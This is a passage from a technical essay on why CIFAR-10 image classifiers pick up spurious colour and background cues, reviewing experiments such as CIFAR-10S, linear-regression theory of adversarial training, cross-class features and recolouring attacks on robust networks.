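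We can compare that figure with what chance would produce. If every picture in a class of *N* images and *G* subgroups had the same probability *p* of a correct answer, the expected value of the squared measure would be

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_w^2]=\frac{(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{N-1}$$

With 1,000 pictures, eight subgroups and *p* = 0.95, the square root is about 1.8 points. Chance would therefore account for more than half of the measured variance. The rest is probably real, and could consist of small differences in many subgroups or steep drops in a few rare ones. Reliance on colour would predict the second pattern.

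However, real differences in accuracy can also arise because some backgrounds make the object harder to see. In the study that supplied the object colours, Chiu and colleagues combined object and background labels to sort the test images by colour contrast. A brown deer on brown ground counts as low contrast, and a brown deer on grass as high. Networks generally did better on high-contrast images, and this trend was stronger for residual networks than for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Background colour can thus affect accuracy even if the network has never linked it with a class.

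Backgrounds also vary with pose and distance. A bird against a blue background is often in flight, so it is likely to be small and seen from below. Pictures that are hard to classify for these kinds of reasons would stay hard under other training methods, which would also explain why the gaps persisted despite extra alterations and pre-training.

The wrong answers are more informative. A network that has linked blue with ships should mistake other things for ships when they appear against blue, while poor visibility alone should produce a wider mix of errors. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning Using Lightweight Architectures* (2021) describes such a pattern in small networks that learned without labels. Most of the methods it compared misclassified aeroplanes as ships. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer, mainly highlighted the blue areas rather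 than the object. Most of the networks also classified pictures with a lot of red as trucks, which the paper attributes to skewed data.

In CIFAR-10, too, trucks are the most common red objects (270 of 681), so an object's own colour can also be predictive because of which pictures were chosen. These observations are suggestive, but aeroplanes and ships share more than their surroundings. Both are often long and pale, and white is the most common object colour for each.

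### CIFAR-10S, a correlation made on purpose

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who created the correlation themselves by turning some of the CIFAR-10 training pictures grey. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, five classes are 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and the other five are the reverse. Each class therefore has 4,750 pictures of one kind and 250 of the other, and the whole training set is half colour and half greyscale. They tested on two complete copies of the test set, one in colour and one in greyscale.

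A colour picture in the training set is 19 times as likely to come from a given mostly-colour class as from a given mostly-grey one. In the test copies, every class has the same share of colour pictures, so the cue is worthless. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on this set and on two others for comparison:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on colour test pictures |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S, split 95 to 5 by class | 89.0% |
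| All greyscale | 93.0% |
| All colour | 95.1% |

The shortage of colour pictures does not explain why the network trained on CIFAR-10S did badly. It was trained on 25,000 colour pictures instead of 50,000, but the network trained on greyscale had none and still did better by four points. CIFAR-10S contains more information than an all-grey version of the same pictures, yet training on it produced a worse network. As expected, when that network made errors on colour test pictures, it mostly predicted the five classes that had been mostly in colour during training.

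If someone knows how the frequencies have changed, they can correct the probabilities. Write *d* for whether a picture is in colour or greyscale. As long as pictures within each combination of class and *d* look the same as before, the corrected probability is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y,d\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{train}}(y,d\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y,d)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,d)}$$

This generalises the adjustment needed in the bird and aeroplane example. To use it, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict class and *d* together. With the correction, the network averaged 90.3% accuracy over the two test copies, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary network.

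Giving the network separate final layers for colour and greyscale pictures, and adding up their scores, raised the average to 92.0%. Penalising the network for retaining any information about *d* lowered it to about 84%. (The paper calls this penalty "adversarial training", but it does not involve small changes to the picture.) The best of these methods reached 92.4% on colour pictures, which is still below the all-grey network's accuracy. The methods also need a label for the spurious attribute of every training picture. CIFAR10-B does not provide these labels for background colour in CIFAR-10, because it covers only the test images.

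In another version of the experiment, ImageNet pictures of similar classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, replaced the greyscale pictures. The only systematic link was then between a class and the collection its pictures came from. The ordinary network averaged 79.4%, and the version with separate final layers 83.5%. Some of the low accuracy may reflect harder pictures, but the gain of four points from separating the collections suggests that the ordinary network had learned to use this artefact of collection as a clue, even though the two sources look only subtly different.

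None of these networks was adversarially trained, and it is unclear whether the colour cue they learned is robust. In a greyscale picture, the red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel, and changing one of them by a single level breaks that equality. Vivid colour is much harder to remove, since the usual ℓ∞ budget can narrow the gap between two channels by only 16 levels. A network could rely on either cue, so CIFAR-10S is strong evidence that ordinary training picks up a spurious colour cue, but only indirect evidence about adversarially trained networks.

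### Why a test set from the same source does not reveal it

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a separate test set. Write *b* for the background and *A*(*y*, *b*) for the classifier's accuracy on pictures of class *y* with that background. Its overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_{y,b}P(y,b)\,A(y,b)$$

If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the frequencies *P*(*y*, *b*) are nearly the same in both. A classifier that depends on the background then does well on the common combinations of class and background, and its failures on the rare ones barely affect its overall accuracy.

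Suppose, for example, that the ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10S is right on 95% of test pictures that are typical of their class, meaning colour pictures from mostly-colour classes and grey pictures from mostly-grey ones. Since it averages 88.5% on the balanced test sets, it would then be right on 82% of the atypical pictures. On a test set with the same 95 to 5 split as the training set, it would score 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 82%, or about 94%, which is close to the 95.1% of a network trained only on colour pictures.

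A newly collected test set helps only if its collectors break the correlation between colour and class. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new pictures of the same ten classes, also drawn from Tiny Images, the collection behind CIFAR-10. The pictures came from the same search engines and reflect the same habits of photography, so most of the aeroplanes are presumably still shown in the sky. The rule that labels blue pictures "aeroplane" and all others "frog" would do about as well there as on the original test set.

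Chiu and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 scored 88.70% on CIFAR-10.1, 6.5 points lower than on the CIFAR-10 test set. So the new pictures are harder or different in some way, but we can't tell from the drop whether colour is involved, because a network that relied on the sky could lose as much accuracy as one that recognised wings.

In principle, labelling the backgrounds, as in CIFAR10-B, avoids the problem because we can then look at *A*(*y*, *b*) directly. In practice, a stronger correlation leaves fewer pictures to test it on. If CIFAR-10.1, with about 200 pictures per class, had the same frequencies as the original test set, it would contain one or two deer on a white background.

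In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) instead chose pictures by colour. They searched seven image sources, including Google, Baidu, Flickr and Pexels, for each of the ten classes, using the sites' colour filters, and removed unsuitable results by hand. This gave 143 sets of pictures, 48 of them cartoons. They made another 37 sets with an image generator, some from prompts that put objects where they do not naturally appear. Each of the 180 sets contains all ten classes. In a set made with a blue filter, blue separates aeroplanes from frogs much less well, because the search favoured blue pictures of both.

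Such sets differ from CIFAR-10 in ways that are harder to anticipate. Sun and colleagues tested methods that estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled pictures. For one residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the estimates were off by an average of 3.6 percentage points on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and its successors, and by 6.7 points on the 180 new sets. The filters changed what the pictures showed as well as their colour, and the same search on two sites returned different images, so a fall in accuracy on one of these sets could come from the colour, the content or the source.

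## How adversarial training can increase reliance on a spurious feature

The networks that picked up a colour cue from CIFAR-10S had ordinary training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. Some researchers have traced adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations, which might suggest that adversarial training would reduce this reliance. The 2022 paper's theory concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its input features. An example with two features shows the mechanism.

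### Two features that fit equally well

Suppose the target *y* is either +1 or −1. In every training example, the core feature equals *y* and the spurious feature equals *s*·*y*, where *s* is the scale of the spurious feature relative to the core one. The model predicts *w*₁ times the core feature plus *w*₂ times the spurious feature, so it fits the training data perfectly whenever *w*₁ + *s*·*w*₂ = 1. If *s* = 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all have zero error.

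An attack affects them differently. As with the linear features discussed earlier, an attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. This norm is the weights' Euclidean length for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞. For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features, it is the largest absolute weight.

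Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the worst-case squared error on one example as

$$\big(|y-w^{\top}x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_{*}\big)^2$$

When a model has more weights than training examples, and the examples are linearly independent, adversarial training with a small enough budget provably selects the weights with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data exactly. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends this result to attackers who can divide their budget unevenly among the examples.

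In the two-feature case, every training example has the same error for given weights, so together they act as a single example. Exact fitting is then optimal for any budget up to the norm of the vector (1, *s*), which is at least 1 for all three kinds of budget. For budgets below 1, adversarial training gives these weights:

| Budget | Scale *s* | Weights (core, spurious) | Dual norm | Spurious share of the prediction | Prediction for *y* = 1 if the correlation reverses |
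|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | (½, ½) | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (⅓, ⅓) | 0.33 | 67% | −0.33 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | (½, ½) | 0.71 | 50% | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 80% | −0.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | any split | 1.00 | 0 to 100% | 1 to −1 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | (0, ½) | 0.50 | 100% | −1 |

With the core feature alone, the dual norm is 1 for every budget. Under ℓ2 with *s* = 1, splitting the weight equally between the two features cuts the norm to 0.71, because the attacker has to divide a fixed length of change between them. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can move both features by the full ε at once, so splitting the weight gains nothing, and using the spurious feature helps only if it is larger than the core feature. At *s* = 2, a weight of ½ on the spurious feature is enough to fit the data and halves the shift the attacker can cause, so all the weight moves to that feature. If *s* is below 1, all the weight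 stays on the core feature.

The last column shows what happens if the spurious feature equals −*s*·*y* in later data. A model that uses only the core feature still predicts 1 when *y* is 1. The ℓ2 model predicts 0 for every example when *s* = 1, and its predictions have the wrong sign when *s* = 2. The ℓ∞ model with *s* = 2 predicts −*y* for every example, although it had no training error and was the hardest to attack.

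Ordinary training can rely on the spurious feature just as much in this example. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes these weights in proportion to (1, *s*), so if it starts from zero, it ends at the same weights as ℓ2 adversarial training. The two features always agree in the training data, so the data doesn't indicate which one is core. To see adversarial training increase reliance beyond that of ordinary training, we need a spurious feature that is an imperfect copy of the core one.

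### The theorem for imperfect correlations

Moayeri and colleagues assume that the target is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle+W$$

where the inputs *X* follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and *W* is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w. The inputs divide into core and spurious features with no overlap. The true weights θ^opt are zero on all the spurious features. These may be correlated with the core features, but they contain no further information about the target once the core features are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training therefore finds θ^opt and ignores the spurious features.

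For an attack with an ℓp budget of ε, the adversarial loss is the expected worst-case squared error:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle)^2\Big]$$

The theorem replaces the maximum and the expectation with a formula:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$$

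Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the prediction error without an attack, and ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm. The constants are *c*₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and *c*₂ = 1 − *c*₁², about 0.36.

To prove the formula, Moayeri and colleagues first show that the strongest attack adds ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error on each example. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the average squared error, plus the squared attack term, plus twice the attack term times the average absolute error. The error is Gaussian, so its average absolute value is *c*₁σ_θ, and rearranging completes the proof. The loss is convex in θ, so an optimiser can find its minimum reliably.

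Adversarial training balances the ordinary error against the dual norm. Moving away from θ^opt increases the error but can reduce the norm. Whether reliance on spurious features rises depends on their correlation with the core features, their scale and the kind of budget, so the theorem alone does not imply that it must.

For one core and one spurious feature, the condition follows from the formula. Let the core feature have a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1, and let the spurious feature have a standard deviation of *s* and a positive correlation ρ with the core feature. Because the target is noisy, the best core weight under attack is a little below 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, a very small spurious weight then recovers some of the lost accuracy while barely changing the Euclidean length of the weights. The best spurious weight is therefore positive for any ρ and *s*, unless the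 budget is so large that the best weights are all zero. Under an ℓ∞ budget, even a small spurious weight adds its full size to the dual norm, so it is worthwhile only if ρ·*s* is greater than 1. The spurious feature's standard deviation must then be at least 11% larger than the core feature's if their correlation is 0.9, and more than twice as large if it is 0.5.

For example, with ρ = 0.9, *s* = 1, noise of 0.1 and a budget of 0.5, ordinary training gives the weights (1, 0). Adversarial training gives about (0.69, 0.25) under ℓ2, while under ℓ∞ the spurious weight stays at zero. If the scale of the spurious feature doubles, ℓ∞ training gives about (0.76, 0.09).

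Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, this share rose with the budget. Under ℓ∞, it stayed near zero when all features had the same scale, but rose when they scaled the spurious features up. In further runs with ℓ1 budgets, the share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, which would be 60% for three out of five. This happens because the ℓ1 dual norm is the largest single weight, so penalising it pushes all the weights towards equal size.

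They also tested how this reliance affects performance when the data change. They trained one model on the core features alone and another on all the features, then changed the data by adding random noise to the coefficients linking the spurious features to the core ones. Which model had the lower loss before the change depended on the settings, but the model trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable to the change. For ℓ∞, they had set the scale of the spurious features to 3, so the ℓ∞ result depends on those features being large.

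### Average colour as a large-scale feature

Scale in this theory means how much a feature varies compared with how far an attacker can move it. An image classifier's input pixels all vary by similar amounts, so none has an unusually large scale. Average colour has a large scale because it adds up many pixels that tend to vary together. That is why average blue was so much harder to disturb than the checkerboard in the earlier comparison.

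Studies of how pictures vary also support this. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applied it to small images and found that a dark-to-bright direction explained about 24% of the variance in one set of object pictures. An orange–blue direction explained 3.3%, and a green–violet direction explained 1.24%. These are large shares for single directions among thousands, although brightness varies much more than hue.

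*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components contain about 72% of the variance. Directions with much smaller variance are useful for ordinary classification but not for robust classification, so a robust network depends more on the high-variance directions. But these are poor predictors. Standard networks given only the first 16 components could fit the training pictures with at least 99% accuracy but generalised badly to new ones.

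Other evidence also suggests that robust networks depend on coarse information. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found that an adversarially trained ResNet-20 reached 76.67% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 77.14% of an ordinary network that used only low-frequency components. Similar accuracies don't prove that the two networks used the same features, and this result isn't specific to colour either.

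The claim that average colour in CIFAR-10 acts like the theory's large-scale spurious feature is therefore an inference, not a result of the theorem. I find it plausible for backgrounds such as sky, but it has two gaps. First, under ℓ∞, the spurious feature has to be larger in scale than the core features, and the outline of a pale aeroplane against a dark background may be large-scale too. None of these measurements compares the scale of average colour with that of core features. Second, the theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, while average colour mixes pixels from the object and the background. Moayeri and colleagues name colour as a case where core and spurious features may be entangled.

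The type of perturbation budget should also affect how much a model relies on colour. Averaging a feature over many pixels makes it harder for an ℓ2 attacker to change, but not for an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel by the full budget. If colour works as the theory suggests, ℓ2 training should favour features spread over a whole background more strongly than ℓ∞ training does.

### From linear regression to trained networks

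The theorem applies to linear regression with unlimited data and predefined features. CIFAR-10 is a ten-class classification task with 50,000 training images, and a deep network trained on it has to learn its features from pixels. Moayeri and colleagues support the theory with tests of deep networks on larger images, but those tests can't extend the proof to deep networks.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analyse linear classifiers with two classes. The attack reduces the classifier's margin, the amount by which its score favours the correct class, by ε times a norm of the weights, so the same kind of penalty appears as in regression. They divide the features into blocks that differ in variance and sensitivity to attack, and calculate the errors exactly in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow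 together. Training can defend some directions without losing accuracy, but defending others reduces it. However, every block in their model helps to determine the label, so the model has no spurious features in the sense used here.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) reach a more mixed conclusion than Moayeri and colleagues. In their model, a core attribute always matches the label and a spurious attribute matches it with a fixed probability, such as 95%. Each attribute produces a feature with two Gaussian clusters, and the feature is more separable when the clusters are further apart relative to their spread. Full adversarial training is hard to analyse, so they study a simpler procedure. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to attack the training examples, then train a second classifier on the altered examples.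 They compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious attribute is uncorrelated with the label.

When the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature and the correlation was strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the training data lowered accuracy on this test. However, ℓ∞ attacks could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate or the core feature was more separable. Standard adversarial training, which uses a new attack at every step, gave matching results on the same kind of artificial data.

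This goes further than the claim that ℓ∞ training leaves reliance unchanged when the spurious feature is small. It may help explain why some of Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than standard networks did, which their theory doesn't account for. In their main calculations, though, Wang, Pan and Wang gave all features the same spread, so a more separable feature was also a larger one, and these results can't show which property matters. All their data were synthetic, and they acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. We therefore can't tell whether colour in CIFAR-10 is in the range where ℓ∞ training helps or where it harms.

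Theory has made less progress with learned features, even for ordinary training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a nonlinear network whose true task is XOR, which can't be solved from either of its two inputs alone. A simpler spurious feature also predicts the label. The paper proves that the spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. It also notes that how nonlinear models learn spurious features is not understood even for basic tasks. Adversarial training complicates the problem further by adding an inner optimisation.

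One prediction of the linear theory has a parallel in deep networks. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, in linear models, ℓ∞ training tends to set many weights to exactly zero, much like the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) discusses a similar effect in deep networks, where ℓ∞ training makes a small part of the input account for much of the prediction. The paper treats this as a weakness because it makes networks less reliable against other alterations, such as noise and occlusion. The parallel makes the linear theory more credible as a guide to deep networks, but relying on a few pixels is different from relying on an average over the whole picture.

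### When the correlation still holds

If a spurious feature makes predictions harder to attack, then a stronger spurious correlation should improve robust accuracy as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 0.25, or about 64 levels out of 255, to one colour channel of every picture. They made most pictures of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer redder, and most pictures of the other five classes greener. The ratio of pictures that followed this rule to pictures that received the opposite shift ranged from 1:1, where the shift is unrelated to class, to 19:1, where 95% of pictures follow the rule.

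ResNet-18 networks trained in the ordinary way were then attacked on test pictures with the same colour rule as in training. A stronger correlation between colour and class raised clean accuracy, as expected from an extra clue. It raised accuracy under attack even more, with a gap between the strongest and weakest correlations up to four times as large as the gap in clean accuracy. Making pictures brighter or darker instead of redder or greener produced the same effect.

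The size of the shift helps explain this. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change the difference between red and green by up to 16 levels, while the two colour shifts differ by up to about 128. An attack that tries to make the network mistake a dog for a cat therefore can't remove the colour cue that separates them. The cue doesn't help the network resist an attack that makes it confuse a cat with a deer, because both usually have the red shift.

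This is good evidence that a spurious colour can improve robustness, at least in networks with ordinary training. It doesn't show that adversarial training would make a network rely on the colour more, and the 64-level signal is much more uniform than natural backgrounds. Still, higher robust accuracy on test pictures from the same source can't rule out such reliance, since the reliance may partly explain the higher score.

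### Features that several classes share

Most of the theory so far treats a feature as evidence for one class against another, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and some features fit several of them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) calls these cross-class features. Its standard example is wheels, which distinguish cars and trucks from animals but not from each other.

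Class attribution similarity, or CAS, measures how much a network uses such features. It is based on the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of learned features. Each attacked test picture gives a list of how much each feature contributes to the score of the picture's class, and these lists are averaged within each class. If two classes have similar average lists, the network uses many of the same features for both. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with no overlap. CAS is the sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of different classes.

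They adversarially trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at pass 108 and then fell, although it kept rising on the training pictures. This is known as robust overfitting. CAS rose and fell with it, at this ℓ∞ budget and at two larger ones:

| Point in training | CAS at 8/255 | CAS at 12/255 | CAS at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 12/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
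|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Most robust point | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

At a budget of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes was about 0.28 at the most robust point in training and 0.10 at the end. Wei and colleagues found the same drop with ℓ2 training, with a vision transformer and on two other image datasets. Standard networks had much lower CAS values than adversarially trained ones usually reach, but the comparison is loose because Wei and colleagues used unaltered images for the standard networks.

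Their explanation is that a shared feature also raises the score of the wrong class, so once the training loss is low, the network can reduce the loss further by dropping shared features and memorising the training images, which hurts its accuracy on new ones. When they trained with softer labels, taken from another network's probabilities, CAS and robust accuracy changed little between the best point in training and the end.

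Wei and colleagues support this with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares another with each of the other two classes. All the features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present. Under their training loss, the weight on shared features falls to zero once the ℓ∞ budget exceeds ½(μ − σ/√π), while the weight on class-specific features stays positive up to μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Yet they also prove that raising the weight on shared features, up to the weight on class-specific ones, always makes the correct class more likely to outscore any given other class under attack. The gain comes from averaging two independent noisy signals. For example, if a class-specific feature alone ranks the two classes correctly 84% of the time, adding the shared feature with equal weight raises this to 92%.

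In their examples, the most robust version of a network attends to a whole car including its wheels, while the final version attends only to the roof. Other examples involve antlers and frogs' eyes. But they acknowledge that not all cross-class features are so easy to interpret. Their measure also doesn't depend on whether a feature belongs to the object. A blue background, which most of the aeroplanes and ships in the test set have, would also count as a cross-class feature. Like wheels, it helps to rule out most of the animals, and using it for both classes would raise a network's CAS for the same reason.

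## How much adversarially trained networks rely on colour

If adversarial training favours colour, as the linear theory suggests it can, an adversarially trained network should do better than a standard one on pictures that contain only colour. It should also lose more accuracy when a picture's colours are changed but its shapes are not. Researchers have tested both predictions, though the closest comparisons for the second come from ImageNet, not CIFAR-10.

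### Pictures reduced to their average colour

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, replaced every pixel of each test picture with the picture's average colour. This leaves a flat square that has no shape or texture and can be described by three numbers. They measured how often ResNet-18 networks still gave the right class. They also ran the test on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes.

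| Training | CIFAR-10, flat pictures | CIFAR-100, flat pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.00% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 | 16.66% | 1.18% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 ε = 1 | 15.57% | 1.40% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 ε = 2 | 17.57% | 2.76% |
| Guessing | 10% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks scored about twice as high as the standard one, which did slightly worse than guessing. With 10,000 test pictures, a different choice of pictures would rarely change these scores by more than a point, so the difference between these networks is real, but it is small. The best rule using only the name of the background colour gets 23% of the test set right, and the adversarially trained networks scored roughly halfway between guessing and that rule. On CIFAR-100, only the largest budget made much difference.

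The CIFAR-10 colour score doesn't rise steadily with the budget: it is lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.5. The score stayed nearly constant while clean accuracy fell from 88.34% to 64.43% as the budget grew from 0.5 to 2, so colour may account for a growing share of the network's remaining accuracy. But Carletti and colleagues give only one score per budget, so we can't tell how much it would vary if they trained the same network again.

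A flat square is also unlike any training picture. A standard network may have learned that blue around a pale winged shape means "aeroplane" and still have no sensible response to blue alone. Its score of 8% is therefore poor evidence that it ignores colour in ordinary photographs, and the CIFAR-10S experiment showed how readily ordinary training picks up a colour cue. The scores of the adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. Their answers vary with average colour in a way that helps them identify the class, even when colour is the only information they have.

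The pattern on ImageNet is similar but fainter. Guessing among its 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

| Network | Standard | ℓ2 ε = 0.5 | ℓ2 ε = 3 | ℓ2 ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.292% | 0.302% | 0.346% | 0.456% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.264% | 0.340% | 0.370% | 0.428% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ×2 | 0.204% | 0.318% | 0.398% | 0.420% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ×4 | 0.184% | 0.312% | 0.446% | 0.404% |
| VGG16 | 0.298% | – | 0.390% | – |

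Carletti and colleagues also tested the first three architectures with ℓ∞ training at budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and the scores ranged from 0.300% to 0.436%. Across both kinds of budget, all 28 adversarially trained networks scored higher than the standard network of the same design. This consistency is the main strength of the result, because the scores are tiny. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the largest score in the table corresponds to 228 correct answers and the ResNet-18 baseline to 146.

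According to the linear theory, ℓ2 training should favour features spread over the whole picture more strongly than ℓ∞ training. The highest ℓ2 score is above the highest ℓ∞ score for each of the three architectures tested with both. For ResNet-50, though, the difference is 214 correct answers against 182, which could easily be chance. The budgets also don't match, since an ℓ2 budget of 5 lets an attacker shift every value in an ImageNet picture by about 3 levels, compared with 8 for the largest ℓ∞ budget.

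Carletti and colleagues attribute the colour bias to a loss of capacity. In adversarially trained networks, more of the internal filters respond to every picture, and more of them duplicate one another. They argue that such a network has difficulty representing complicated patterns and relies on simple ones such as colour. They didn't test this by changing a network's capacity and measuring its use of colour. Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They froze an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (ε = 2) and retrained only its last layer on unaltered pictures. Clean accuracy rose from 64.43% to 72.23%, while robust accuracy fell from 33.38% to 20.36%. The network had therefore already computed predictive features that its original last layer wasn't fully using, and using them made it easier to attack. The linear theory describes this same trade-off, which can arise without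 any shortage of capacity.

### Coloured borders

In their other colour test, Carletti and colleagues painted a red, green, blue or white frame over the edge of each picture. The frame was 1 to 4 pixels thick on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 20 on ImageNet. People can easily recognise the object inside a thin frame, but the adversarially trained networks lost much more accuracy than the standard ones. With a 5-pixel frame on ImageNet, which covers less than 9% of the picture, they lost more than twice as much accuracy as the standard networks.

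On a medium-grey CIFAR-10 picture, a red frame one pixel thick raises average red by about 15 levels and lowers average green and blue by the same amount, nearly twice the change an ℓ∞ attacker with the usual budget can make. A frame four pixels thick moves each average by about 56 levels. A network that relied on average colour would therefore lose accuracy on framed pictures, even if it resisted every change it had met in training.

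However, a one-pixel frame also hides 12% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and a four-pixel frame hides 44%. Every frame adds four long, straight, high-contrast edges. Since adversarially trained networks depend on coarse structure, these edges might mislead them whatever the frame's colour.

Another test by Carletti and colleagues supports this doubt. They placed four copies of an ImageNet picture side by side in a larger image, which has exactly the same average colour as the original. Adversarially trained networks again lost more accuracy than standard ones. So these networks are more sensitive to an unusual layout even when the average colour stays the same, and this sensitivity probably explains some of the accuracy they lost when frames were added.

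The differences between frame colours are better evidence of reliance on colour. Red and blue frames of the same thickness hide the same pixels and add edges in the same places. Yet accuracy varied more with frame colour in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. Colour must account for some of this, although white frames also differ from the others in brightness. A frame in the picture's average colour would have been a useful control, because it hides the same pixels and adds edges but barely changes that average.

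### Recolouring attacks on CIFAR-10

The earliest colour tests on CIFAR-10 were attacks, in which a program searches for a colour change that makes the network fail. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). They shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, and left the value unchanged. For each picture, they tried new random shifts until the network gave a wrong answer or 1,000 attempts had failed.

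Shifting the colours of the pictures cut a standard VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so resisting small changes to each pixel gave it almost no protection against large changes of colour. A VGG16 network trained on both original and colour-shifted pictures kept 69.1% accuracy, which shows that most of the altered pictures could still be classified.

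With so many attempts per picture, both networks' accuracy fell close to zero, so we can't tell from this result which of them relied on colour more. The share of pictures misclassified after a single random hue shift would be more informative. It was just over 14% for the standard network, but Hosseini and Poovendran don't report it for the adversarially trained one.

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) limited how far their attack could move any colour. The attack applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so all pixels of a given red become the same new red. The function has to be smooth, meaning that similar colours move in similar directions. The limit was about 25 levels per channel when the attack used red, green and blue values, and 6% of the range in each dimension when it used CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from hue and in which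 distances roughly match perceived differences.

The attacks targeted 32-layer residual networks and a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack.

| Training | No attack | Recolouring, RGB | Recolouring, CIELUV | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% |
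| TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial, recolouring | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Standard, greyscale input | 88.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, recolouring, greyscale input | 85.8% | 40.8% | 38.9% | 4.2% |

The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 50.6% accuracy against the stronger recolouring attack, compared with 3.0% for the standard network. It also did better than the network trained on recolouring attacks. These results appear to contradict the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely more on colour.

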